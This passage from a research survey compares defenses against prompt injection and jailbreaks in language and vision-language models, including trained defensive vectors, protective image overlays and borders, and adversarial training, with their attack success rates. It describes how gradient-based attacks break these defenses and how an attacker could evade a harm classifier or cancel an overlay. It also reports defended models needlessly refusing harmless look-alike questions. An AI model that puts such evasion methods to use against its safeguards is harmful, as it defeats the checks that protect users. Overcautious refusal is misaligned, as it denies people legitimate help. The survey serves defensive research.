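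Fine-tuning is also an unreliable standard of comparison, because attacks have broken fine-tuned defenses. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) broke a Llama-3 model fine-tuned with SecAlign in 57% of attempts by optimizing the planted text to draw the model's attention away from everything else. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against a later SecAlign model from 2% to 96%.

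Outsiders could not run this search on a closed commercial model. The goal was also easy, since a single fixed word is a much shorter target than the commands an attacker would need to steal data. The 48.8% average is therefore weak evidence of how often a real attack would work, but it does show that the near-zero rates on handwritten injections are the result of weak attacks.

### Why the vectors work

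Some models need more vectors than others. On Llama3.1-8B, a single vector cut the success rate of AlpacaFarm's handwritten injections from 69.2% to 0.5%, and adding more helped little. On Falcon3-7B, 70.2% of attacks still succeeded with one vector, 4.8% with five and 0.5% with twenty. With twenty, Falcon3's win rate on ordinary questions dropped from 30.7% to 28.3%, so Chen and colleagues chose five for all four models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system that uses twenty on a version of Llama 3.1-8B.

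The vectors' position in the input matters far more. The table shows the results on Llama3.1-8B when Chen and colleagues trained vectors for the end of the input instead of the start.

| Vectors | Win rate, start | Win rate, end | ASR, start | ASR, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 29.0% | 14.6% | 0% | 0% |

Placed at the end of the input, the vectors stopped every attack but ruined the model's answers, which had won 29.1% of comparisons without a defense. Chen and colleagues attribute this to each token drawing only on what came before it. Vectors at the start can therefore influence how the model processes the instruction and the data, while vectors at the end can affect only the answer. The result also shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading, because a model that no longer gives useful answers will not print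 the attacker's word either.

The vectors also worked better when training started from random numbers than from the embeddings of real text, whereas Lester and colleagues had found that soft prompts for ordinary tasks work best when training starts from the embeddings of real words. A single vector that started from the embedding of a space let through 7.7% of attacks, compared with 0.5% for a random start. Twenty vectors that started from a written safety instruction stopped all the attacks but had a win rate of 25.7%, compared with 29.0% for twenty that started from random numbers.

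Chen and colleagues link this to the size of the vectors. In Llama3.1-8B, the absolute values of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding add up to an average of 34 for ordinary tokens and 4,332 for the trained vectors. They infer that real tokens that protect the model equally well are almost impossible to find. They also suggest that starting from random vectors helps because their values are large, which gives the optimizer a larger space to search.

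The vectors' size is weaker evidence than it looks. Their values started as random draws from a standard normal distribution, so each vector's size was already about 3,270 before training, which is most of its final size. When Chen and colleagues trained one random vector with a tenth of the usual learning rate, it probably stayed close to where it started, and 71.6% of attacks succeeded, about as many as with no defense. Large values alone therefore do not protect the model, and the vector's direction must matter as well.

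A vector's distance from real embeddings doesn't prove that no string of real tokens could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues tested one automated search for defensive text, in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised a prompt. On Llama3-8B, the resulting text protected as well as the vectors did against TaskTracker's injections, but the model's win rate on SEP fell from 50.0% to 1.1%. The approach gave much less protection on the other three models. Because the search used no gradients, these results don't show how well a GCG-style suffix like RPO's would do.

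One vector trained with SecAlign's loss stopped every attack on Llama3.1-8B but cut the win rate to 18.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few vectors are not enough to learn the harder objective of favoring one answer while avoiding another.

### Ignoring an injection and losing the text

A model can avoid obeying an injected instruction by treating it as part of the text it is working on or by ignoring it. When the task is translation, only the first is correct, because the model must translate every sentence, including one that reads like a command. Both behaviors count as safe in ordinary tests of attack success.

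Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 examples that separate the two. In one, the task is to list every university mentioned in a document, and someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the inserted question answers "California", one that treats it as text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The other tasks are counting, editing and translation.

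On Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens cut the share of insertions that the model obeyed from 49.1% to 1.9%, but raised the share it ignored from 7.7% to 53.7%. With SecAlign, the model obeyed 0.7% and ignored 26.1%. Among the insertions that the undefended model had obeyed, Hermon and colleagues found that the model handled 54.0% correctly with SecAlign. With DefensiveTokens, it handled 26.8% correctly and ignored 60.3%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, DefensiveTokens similarly raised the share of insertions ignored from 18.6% to 56.5%.

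The training targets help explain this. The target for an attacked input is the answer to the same input without the injection, so the loss rewards the model for behaving as though the injected text did not exist. The targets can't fully explain the problem, because SecAlign lost much less of the text even though its preferred answers also respond only to the user's instruction. The AlpacaEval2 scores could not have revealed the problem because they come from inputs without injections. A summarizer may lose nothing important by skipping a suspicious sentence, but an operator who uses DefensiveTokens for translation or document editing risks losing legitimate sentences that happen to be phrased as instructions.

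### Marking where the data begins

DefensiveTokens sit in front of the whole input, so they don't mark which part is untrusted, and the model has to rely on its ordinary markers to separate the user's message from the outside data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, trained four vectors that mark the start and end of both the instruction and the data. Using the same four models and collection of examples, they reported lower attack success rates than DefensiveTokens on most tests. On SEP, the rate was between 1.6% and 2.0% depending on the model, compared with 2.8% to 6.7% for DefensiveTokens.

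To isolate the effect of position, Zhao, Xu and colleagues also trained four vectors at the start of the input. On Llama3.1-8B, 33.8% of SEP's attacks succeeded against these vectors, compared with 3.4% against four vectors at the boundaries. However, Chen and colleagues had already reached 2.8% on the same model and benchmark with five vectors at the start, and the rate stayed below 4.3% in each of five separate training runs. The poor result for the start position is therefore probably due in part to how Zhao, Xu and colleagues trained those vectors, and the advantage of marking the boundaries is more likely a few percentage points than thirty.

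They also tried adding a preference term, computed from pairs of answers, to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 instead of replacing that loss. On Llama3.1-8B, this lowered the attack success rate on SEP from 3.4% to 2.0% with no drop in the win rate on AlpacaFarm.

Their adaptive attack placed forged copies of the markers around the injected instruction and succeeded at most 0.48% of the time on any model. But the training data had included the same kinds of forgery, and the attack did not use gradient-based search, so this result isn't comparable to the 24.6% to 73.6% success rates that GCG achieved against DefensiveTokens.

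### A soft prompt against jailbreaks: the Safety Reminder

Chen and colleagues point out that DefensiveTokens do not protect against jailbreaks. The tokens are trained to make the model follow the user's instruction, so a soft prompt meant to stop jailbreaks needs refusals among its training targets.

Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, trained a soft prompt for vision-language models and inserted it in the middle of the answer. They had noticed that jailbroken models often begin to comply and then add a warning or refusal near the end, which they call "delayed safety awareness". They found these passages by searching for phrases such as "is illegal" or "It is important to note", so some may be routine disclaimers. Still, the pattern suggested that a model might refuse if prompted to reconsider early in the answer.

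The reminder consists of four vectors, written s. For a harmful query, Tang and colleagues wrote the beginning of a harmful answer, put the vectors after it and trained them to make a refusal follow. For a harmless query, they cut a good answer at a random point and trained the vectors to let it continue. The full loss is

−log p(refusal | harmful query, start of harmful answer, s) − α · log p(rest of answer | harmless query, start of answer, s) + β · (classifier loss)

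where α and β are weights. The last term trains a small classifier, which reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the exchange is harmful. While the model writes, the classifier checks every 16 tokens, and the program inserts the vectors only if the estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.9. The training set was small, with 227 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless examples.

Tang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. The first used harmful requests from three benchmarks, either written out or hidden in pictures. The second used PGD to optimize an image until the model began its answers with a promise to comply. For comparison, they trained an ordinary soft prompt of eight vectors on the same data and put it before the user's query. The table gives average attack success rates.

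| Model | Attack | No defense | Soft prompt before query | Safety Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Benchmarks | 76.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Optimized images | 94.2% | 61.8% | 3.6% |
| MiniGPTv2-7B | Benchmarks | 18.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MiniGPTv2-7B | Optimized images | 91.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Benchmarks | 19.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Optimized images | 95.4% | 53.0% | 7.9% |

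The two soft prompts did equally well on the benchmarks, but the reminder did better against optimized images. Such an image pushes the model toward a harmful opening, and a soft prompt placed before the query has to counteract that push as the answer begins. The reminder comes after the opening, when the image has already had most of its intended effect. Position may not explain the whole gap, since the reminder was also used with the classifier and trained on answers that began badly.

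Inserting vectors this late did not ruin the answers, although it did when Chen and colleagues put theirs at the end of the input. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, LLaVA's score fell from 31.4 to 31.0 and Qwen2-VL's from 59.0 to 55.8, whereas the soft prompt before the query cut Qwen2-VL's score to 31.3. Refusals of harmless queries rose by one to three percentage points, and the models generated text about 10% more slowly.

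The classifier raises many false alarms, and the harmless training examples help LLaVA keep answering despite them. In a test on LLaVA with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, the classifier caught 98.5% of the harmful ones but also flagged about 55 of the harmless ones. LLaVA refused only 1.8% of MM-Vet's harmless questions, which suggests that it usually kept answering after a false alarm. When Tang and colleagues removed the harmless examples from the loss used to train the vectors, attack success rates fell to 1% or less, but LLaVA's MM-Vet score dropped to 28.7.

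The reminder cannot remove what the model has already written. In one published example, LLaVA gives the first step of a harmful plan before refusing, so an operator who streams answers would show that step to the user. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test text attacks such as GCG. They also report no attack designed to evade the classifier. An attacker with the model's weights could optimize an image to keep the estimated probability of harm below 0.9, and the program would then never insert the vectors.

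## Protective images: overlays and trained borders

With a vision-language model, the operator can also put a defensive input in the picture. Inserting a soft prompt requires direct access to the model's embeddings, but an altered image can pass through any interface that accepts pictures. But the defense must leave the user's picture recognizable to the model. Some researchers lay the defense over the picture, and others put it around the edge.

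### An overlay that the model reads as an instruction

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, introduced an overlay method called ESIII, short for "Embedding Security Instructions Into Images". They wrote ten short instructions, such as "Safety takes the highest priority", and used PGD to find an image that the model describes in those words. If q is a request to describe the image d, and s₁ to s₁₀ are the instructions, the search minimizes

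−log p(s₁ | q, d) − log p(s₂ | q, d) − … − log p(s₁₀ | q, d)

The search starts from a blank image and can change each pixel by at most 32 of 256 brightness levels. The ten sentences are alternative answers to the same request, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The loss therefore cannot fall below 23.0, its value when the model assigns each sentence a probability of 0.1.

When a query arrives, the program adds the pixel values of d to those of the user's picture and clips any result that falls outside the valid range. It also puts two of the ten instructions, chosen at random, before the user's text. The program uses the same d for every query, and the defense adds negligible computation. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, harmless queries took an average of 1.84 seconds with the defense and 1.81 without it.

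The search uses no harmful queries, refusals or user pictures, so it does not test two things that ESIII depends on: that the model will obey the sentence instead of only reading it out, and that the sentence will survive being mixed with another picture.

Hao and colleagues tested this on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 harmful requests in 13 categories. Most of the harmful content is in the picture, for example in a phrase written below a generated scene, while the user's text sounds innocent. The table gives attack success rates.

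| Model | No defense | Text instructions | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.30% | 67.34% | 10.46% | 5.22% |
| MiniGPT4-v2-13B | 72.92% | 66.09% | 4.65% | 3.78% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85% | 83.26% | 12.84% | 2.15% |

The image accounted for most of the reduction. The written instructions had little effect alone, but on LLaVA-1.5-13B, using them with the image halved the rate compared with the image alone.

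An overlay could also stop these attacks simply by making the phrase in the picture harder to read. The ablation has no overlay of random noise, which would have tested this, but there is some indirect evidence against it. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the attack success rate rose from 5.2% to 33.6% when Hao and colleagues replaced the specific instructions to check the picture with vague ones, and to 32.6% when they made all the instructions longer. If the overlay worked only by obscuring the picture, the wording of the instructions should make little difference. Changes to the accompanying text may explain part of the rise, but the text had only a modest effect in the ablation.

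ESIII also seemed to protect against harmful plain-text requests. On 520 such requests, LLaVA-1.5-13B's attack success rate fell from 40.2% to 2.6%. However, attaching any image can make some models more cautious. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same questions with and without a blank white picture and used no defense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless but risky-sounding questions without the picture and 63% with it. The blank picture also lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. It had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, so it may not affect LLaVA-1.5-13B either. Still, a test of a protective image on text queries should include a plain image for comparison.

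### Two other overlays

*UniGuard*, an earlier method, has no safe answer as its target. Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UniGuard*, took 574 harmful sentences from AdvBench and searched for noise n that makes them less likely when the program adds it to an adversarial image x:

minimize over n: log p(c₁ | x + n) + log p(c₂ | x + n) + …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the harmful sentences. There is no minus sign, so this loss has no lower limit. The search can keep gaining by making an already improbable sentence even less probable, and nothing in the formula specifies what the model should write instead. UniGuard also adds a text suffix, either optimized token by token or written by hand.

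Oh and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with adversarial images and text meant to draw out toxic replies, and software scored the replies for toxicity. The attack success rate fell from 81.6% to 25.2% with the noise and the optimized suffix, and to 25.7% with the noise and a handwritten sentence. With the noise alone, the rate was 38.8% when the noise was limited to 64 brightness levels and 53.7% when it was limited to 32. Slightly blurring the picture, which needs no optimization, cut the rate to 39.0%. Much of the noise's protection may therefore come from damaging the attacker's tuned pixels.

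Li, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Attack as Defense*, used only the image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors for the language model. They made a picture of a written warning, then optimized a second image until the encoder gave it nearly the same vectors:

minimize over d: ‖E(warning picture) − E(d)‖

where E is the encoder. Many vision-language models share an encoder called CLIP, so a defender can optimize one image for all of them without computing gradients through any language model. The program pastes the image at a random place in the user's picture, at 70% opacity and covering a quarter of the area, and adds a written safety instruction.

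Their ablation on LLaVA-1.5 had the opposite result to that of Hao and colleagues. On a small version of MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate was 75.0% without a defense, 74.4% with the image alone, 51.2% with the text alone and 38.7% with both. The image had almost no effect by itself, but it made the text more effective.

One possible explanation is that the two methods optimize for different targets. ESIII optimizes the image through the language model so that the model produces the instruction. Matching the encoder's vectors only gives the model a representation of a warning sign, which does not necessarily change its output. But the ESIII overlay also covers the whole picture, while the patch leaves three-quarters of it untouched, including much of any harmful text. The two groups also used different written instructions. A fair comparison would use the same coverage and instructions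 and change only the optimization target.

### Moving the defense to the border

Zhang and colleagues argue that overlays face an unavoidable trade-off. A strong overlay damages the edges, textures and colors that the model needs, while a weak one leaves the optimizer little to work with. Their method, DAVSP, shrinks the user's picture and surrounds it with a trained border:

new image = mask × border pixels + shrunken picture

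The mask is 1 in the border and 0 elsewhere, so the defense never changes a pixel of the shrunken picture. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so a border 30 pixels wide leaves 276 by 276 for the picture, about two-thirds of the area. The search can adjust fewer pixels than it could with an overlay, but it can give them any color. Shrinking the picture also lowers its resolution, which could make small print harder to read.

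DAVSP also changes the training target. A loss based only on the model's words can let it apologize and then give a harmful answer, so Zhang and colleagues trained the border partly on the model's internal activations, in three steps.

First, they ran 470 harmful queries that the model already refused and 470 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the last input token in a middle layer. Subtracting the average for the harmless queries from the average for the harmful ones gives a direction, which they scaled to length 1:

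v = (mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) / ‖mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation‖

Second, they measured how far any query x lies along this direction. With h(x) as the query's activations, the projection is

s(x) = v · h(x)

A high value means the model's internal state resembles its state for queries it refuses. The thresholds are the average projections of the two original groups, μ₊ for harmful queries and μ₋ for harmless ones.

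Third, they trained the border to move harmful queries up to μ₊ or beyond, and harmless ones down to μ₋ or below:

loss for a harmful query = max(0, μ₊ − s(x))

loss for a harmless query = max(0, s(x) − μ₋)

Suppose the thresholds μ₊ and μ₋ are 6 and 2, and a batch contains one harmful query with a projection of 3.5 and one harmless query with a projection of 2.8. The harmful query is 2.5 short of its threshold and the harmless one is 0.8 over, so the average loss is 1.65. If training moves the projections to 6.4 and 1.9, both losses are zero and the search stops pushing them. Zhang and colleagues first tried a version without thresholds, which rewarded pushing the two groups apart without limit and badly damaged the model's ordinary answers.

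The full loss adds one-tenth of the usual −log p of the desired answer, which is either a refusal or an ordinary reply. If −log p averages 1.6 in the example, the total starts at 1.65 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.81.

This approach works only if the direction influences refusals rather than just correlating with them. To check, Zhang and colleagues changed the projections directly inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, without a border. They used FigStep, a benchmark of 500 harmful requests shown as images of text. Raising low projections to μ₊ increased the resist success rate from 43.0% to 70.4%, and lowering high ones to μ₋ reduced it to 38.6%. The smaller effect of lowering is unsurprising because the model already failed to resist most of these requests.

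### What the border and the activation loss contribute

Zhang and colleagues trained a border, called DAVSP, for LLaVA-1.5-13B on 600 harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench and 100 harmless ones from MM-Vet, and combined it with a handwritten safety prompt called AdaShield-S. FigStep is a harder test because the training included none of its examples. On FigStep, the resist success rate was 43.0% without a defense, 44.2% with the written prompt alone and 84.2% with the border added. With the same prompt, ESIII reached 70.8% and UniGuard 46.8%. On the hardest part of MM-SafetyBench, excluding the training examples, the rate was 82.0% with the written prompt and 98.7% with DAVSP.

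Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, gained less from its own trained border. The written prompt alone raised its FigStep rate from 73.6% to 96.8%, and the border raised it to 99.2%. A border trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B also added little to the written prompt on most other models.

Zhang and colleagues trained overlays and borders on LLaVA-1.5-13B, each with and without the activation loss, to separate the effects of the two innovations. The last three columns measure usefulness, and higher is better in every column.

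| Position | Activation loss | FigStep RSR | MM-Vet | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | No | 59.2% | 32.7 | 1,522 | 55.0 |
| Overlay | Yes | 76.2% | 34.0 | 1,516 | 55.9 |
| Border | No | 67.0% | 37.0 | 1,580 | 61.4 |
| Border | Yes | 84.2% | 39.1 | 1,602 | 63.6 |

The activation loss added 17 percentage points to the resist success rate for both overlays and borders, while switching from an overlay to a border added 8. The two gains are almost independent, so someone who had to keep an overlay could still benefit from the activation loss. The border improved usefulness more, raising the LLaVA-Bench score by 6 to 8 points, compared with 1 to 2 for the activation loss.

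### The dispute over lost usefulness

Hao and colleagues report that ESIII slightly improves ordinary answers. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score rose from 36.8 to 38.1 and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 47.9 to 48.9. They suggest that instructions such as "Think carefully before answering any question" help the model reason. Zhang and colleagues tested ESIII on LLaVA-1.5-13B and found lower scores on all three of their benchmarks.

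| Defense | MM-Vet | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 1,818 | 69.8 |
| AdaShield-S text alone | 38.7 | 1,538 | 63.6 |
| UniGuard image + AdaShield-S | 29.9 | 1,356 | 49.7 |
| ESIII image + AdaShield-S | 37.6 | 1,403 | 56.5 |
| DAVSP border + AdaShield-S | 39.1 | 1,602 | 63.6 |

The set-ups differ mainly in the text. To compare the images fairly, Zhang and colleagues paired all of them with the AdaShield-S prompt, which replaced ESIII's own instructions. That prompt alone accounts for 280 of the 415 points that ESIII appears to lose on MME, leaving 135 for the overlay if the two effects add up. On LLaVA-Bench, it accounts for 6.2 of the 13.3 points.

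Other papers also found that AdaShield's prompts reduce acceptable answers to harmless questions. When Hao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, AdaShield lowered the share of harmless questions with an acceptable answer from 95.6% to 66.1%, while ESIII lowered it to 91.4%. ESIII's wording seems to have limited the loss, since its share dropped to 81.3% when they removed the instructions to reason step by step. The test by Zhang and colleagues is therefore a reasonable comparison of images, but a poor measure of the complete ESIII system.

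MM-Vet is too small to settle the disagreement on LLaVA-1.5-13B. It has only 218 questions, so the gain that Hao and colleagues report amounts to about three questions. Zhang and colleagues used 100 of the questions for training, leaving 118 for testing, and the loss they measured amounts to about two. The evidence for harm is stronger on Qwen2-VL-7B, which Hao and colleagues did not test. The written prompt lowered that model's MM-Vet score from 63.2 to 61.4, and adding the ESIII overlay lowered it to 55.9.

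MME scores perception and reasoning separately, and nearly all of ESIII's loss on LLaVA-1.5-13B was in perception. The written prompt alone lowered the perception score from 1,531 to 1,258. Since the prompt doesn't alter the image, it must have changed how the model answers, perhaps by making it refuse or hedge. Adding the overlay lowered the score further, to 1,124, and damage to the image is a plausible cause of that second drop. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that ESIII could hurt accuracy on small objects and fine detail, but their own benchmarks were less likely than MME to reveal this weakness.

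The conflict over UniGuard is harder to explain. Oh and colleagues found that it barely changed accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures (82.0% to 81.8%), and that MM-Vet scores changed little with noise of up to 32 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of more than nine points on MM-Vet, with less than one point due to the written prompt. Stronger noise could account for some of the gap, since Oh and colleagues also saw larger losses at 64 levels. Li, Wang and Fang report that their own patch lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score substantially, from 31.1 to 23.9.

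DAVSP did no worse than its written prompt alone on any of the three benchmarks, and on MME it recovered 64 of the 280 points lost with the prompt. Its MM-Vet score may be inflated because the training data included questions from that benchmark, but it included none from the other two. The border itself therefore seems to reduce performance little, and a milder written prompt might avoid most of the remaining loss.

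Operators could also apply the defense only when it seems necessary. Zhang and colleagues combined DAVSP with ECSO, a method in which the model checks its own answer and, if it looks unsafe, tries again with a caption in place of the picture. When they added the border only after ECSO flagged an answer, the resist success rate on FigStep was 86.8% and the MME score stayed at the undefended level. With the border on every picture, the rate rose to 94.2%, but the MME score fell to 1,602. ECSO alone reached 80.8% with no loss on MME, so adding the border selectively gained only six percentage points. In tests by Hao and colleagues, ECSO was slower, taking 4.1 seconds per harmless query, and stopped very few attacks on MM-SafetyBench.

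The safety figures in the two papers aren't directly comparable either. On the same model and the same kind of MM-SafetyBench picture, Hao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 78.3% without a defense, while the resist success rate in the DAVSP paper corresponds to 34.5%. The two papers used different language models as judges. In some categories, Hao and colleagues also counted an answer as harmful if it discussed politics or gave financial advice without a disclaimer.

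### Images and vectors trained on the same examples

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared an image overlay with a soft prompt in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*. They trained each on the same 1,000 examples, placing the soft prompt's 100 to 300 vectors between the picture and the user's text. For harmful pictures, the loss was −log p(refusal). For harmless ones, it was the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the defense, which penalizes any change in behavior.

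The questions paired with the harmful pictures took a few typical forms, so a defense could learn to refuse based on the wording alone. To prevent this, Li, Yao and colleagues paired 400 harmless pictures with nearly the same questions. For example, a question about how to cause an injury shown in one picture became a question about how to train someone to fly the airplane shown in another.

The table shows how often the models refused harmful queries and a sample of 400 ordinary harmless ones.

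| Model | Defense | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | None | 24.8% | 0.25% | 51.3 |
| | Image | 84.2% | 7.75% | 47.4 |
| | Vectors | 81.9% | 0.50% | 50.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | None | 19.0% | 0.50% | 45.7 |
| | Image | 64.5% | 5.75% | 43.6 |
| | Vectors | 65.6% | 1.75% | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 7.7% | 0% | 30.9 |
| | Image | 49.5% | 6.25% | 29.4 |
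| | Vectors | 52.0% | 1.50% | 29.7 |

The two forms were about equally good at triggering refusals, but the image caused more needless refusals and lowered MM-Vet scores more on every model. Li, Yao and colleagues suggest that the image does more harm because it changes the picture itself. This supports the case against overlays, although they did not test a border. On this evidence, an operator has little reason to choose an overlay unless they can send only pictures and text and so can't insert vectors.

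Both forms worked best on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which had the strongest safety training for text. In that model, harmful and harmless text produced clearly different activations in layers 9 to 20, but harmful and harmless pictures did not. With either defense, the activations for harmful pictures also began to differ from those for harmless ones in these layers. The defenses therefore seem to extend the model's recognition of harmful text to harmful pictures, which may be why they work less well on models that recognize harmful text poorly.

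The look-alike questions were essential, but they did not eliminate refusals of harmless queries. Without them, the image defense on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refused 93% of harmless queries worded like the harmful ones and only 59% of harmful queries. With them, it still refused 35% of such look-alikes when Li, Yao and colleagues used new pictures of flowers and fruit, and the soft prompt refused 38%. The 0.5% rate in the table therefore applies to ordinary questions and is a poor guide to how often harmless questions that sound like an attack are refused. Selective refusal is easier when the picture is known in advance. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, optimized a separate overlay for each photograph, which made BLIP-2 withhold private details in 93% of cases while keeping 92% of its ordinary answers.

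### Attackers missing from the tests

Most of these studies tested adversarial images that an attacker had prepared for an undefended model. Hao and colleagues used a published method to make such images for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and ESIII cut their success rate from 62.0% to 1.4%. Oh and colleagues tested UniGuard similarly and assumed that attackers could not see the defense. Their result with simple blurring shows that these images are fragile, so any overlay is likely to disrupt them. The patch from Li, Wang and Fang lowered the success rate of adversarial images on LLaVA-1.5 from 89.0% to 47.5%, but their written instruction had already lowered it to 53.5%. Li, Yao and colleagues tested harmful pictures and questions without adversarial optimization.

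Zhang and colleagues excluded attackers with access to the model's weights from their main tests, arguing that such attackers are rare when a model is available only through an interface. In one stress test with that access, they optimized adversarial images for 100 queries from MM-SafetyBench, randomly resizing the picture during the search, which should help the attack survive the shrinking. LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 93% of these attacks with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels.

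The random border is a good control because it also shrinks the picture and comes with the same written prompt, so the difference of 12 attacks in 100 is probably a real effect of training the border. The test is weaker evidence of how well DAVSP resists a strong attacker. The written prompt alone had resisted 82% of ordinary queries on the hardest part of the same benchmark, so the adversarial images may have added little to the attack. It is also unclear from the description whether the attacker's search took account of the border.

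An attacker who knew the defense could get around an overlay more easily than a border. ESIII adds the same pixel values to every picture, so an attacker who knew those values could largely cancel them in advance. Attackers cannot cancel a border because they control only the picture inside it. They could still optimize that picture with the border in place, and computing the gradient would be as easy for them as it was for the defender.

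## Training a model on optimized attacks: Adversarial Self-Distillation

A developer can use the same search for adversarial training, which changes the weights so that the model resists attacks without a defensive input added to every query. The developer alternates between attacking the model and updating it, as Mądry and colleagues did with image classifiers. Each update makes a chosen answer, usually a refusal, more probable for the attacked requests, and ordinary answers more probable for harmless ones. Attacks on language models take much more computation to find than attacks on image classifiers, and the right answer is harder to specify than an image's label.

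### Cheaper attacks

Most of the cost of a GCG attack comes from testing candidate tokens, which a search over embeddings does not need to do.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation needed for embedding attacks with that for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. Each R2D2 attack took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model, while an embedding attack took 10 of each. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks. R2D2 used batches four times as large, so it took roughly 120 times as long per example, which is close to the ratio of total passes.

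The saving is useful only if a model trained on embedding attacks also resists text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it often does. PAIR succeeded against Zephyr-7B 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% after R2D2, although they tested only 40 requests. PAIR's success rate stayed high on two of their other models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B.

*SecPO* (2026) found that embedding training defended against prompt injection no better than training on a fixed set of text injections. On the SEP benchmark, six versions of embedding training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, while training on the fixed set left 1.8%. MixAT is a compromise that adds some token attacks to embedding training, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its run time is similar.

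### Short suffixes in training, longer ones in attacks

Developers who train on text can save computation by keeping the suffixes short. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the length needed in training grows only with the square root of the length the model must resist. The quantity that matters in their theory is

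ratio = √(suffix length in the attack) / (suffix length in training)

They proved the result for a much simpler system than a chatbot: a single linear attention layer that learns to fit a line from N examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M extra examples and can shift each by a limited amount, much as a jailbreaker chooses the M tokens of a suffix. Fu and colleagues worked out which weights training converges to, using a simplified upper bound on the loss. They then showed that the error under attack is at most of the order

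d + d²/N + N² · (M in the attack)² / (M in training)⁴

where d is the number of features in each example. Only the last term depends on suffix length, and it equals N² times the fourth power of the ratio.

Suppose a developer trains on 20-token suffixes and attackers use 30 tokens. The ratio is √30 / 20, or 0.27. If attackers move to 120 tokens, the ratio doubles to 0.55 and the last term becomes 16 times as large. Training on 40-token suffixes brings the ratio back to 0.27, so the training suffix only has to double when the attack becomes four times as long. On Vicuna-7B, going from 20 to 40 tokens lengthened training by about a third, from 13.8 to 18.2 hours. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show that training on 11 tokens, the square root of 120, is enough to resist 120-token attacks.

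Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack was GCG, its success rate rose with the ratio on every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes.

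These results support training on short suffixes, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. A different formula, such as attack length divided by training length, would probably also correlate with the success rate. The pattern was less consistent for other suffix attacks, in some cases because training had already reduced their success to almost zero. But on Llama-3-8B, the success of an attack called GCQ did not correlate with the ratio.

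Training on longer suffixes also gave no consistent extra protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate was 84% before training, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, 42% with 20 tokens, and 55% with 50.

### Why a stock refusal is not enough

Many methods train the model to answer every attack with the same sentence, such as "Sorry, I can't do that." This can teach the model to associate that sentence with superficial features of the training requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely. Asking politely also got it to answer harmful requests.

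*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) identifies another problem with training on a stock refusal. This training adjusts the model's predictions at each word of that refusal, but doesn't directly train what the model does after a different opening, such as "Sure, here is". The paper proves that two models can have the same training loss even if one always switches to a refusal after such an opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently. In a real network these predictions share weights, so the loss allows this difference between models, but training may not produce it.

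Akhondzadeh and colleagues found evidence of this problem in a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a method from earlier in 2026 that uses a wide range of generated prompts but trains toward a fixed refusal. Of the model's 100,000 answers to harmful requests, 99.7% were the same sentence. When they forced the model to begin with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, it almost never refused directly. It seldom gave harmful help either, and usually stopped abruptly or repeated a meaningless token.

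### The model as its own teacher

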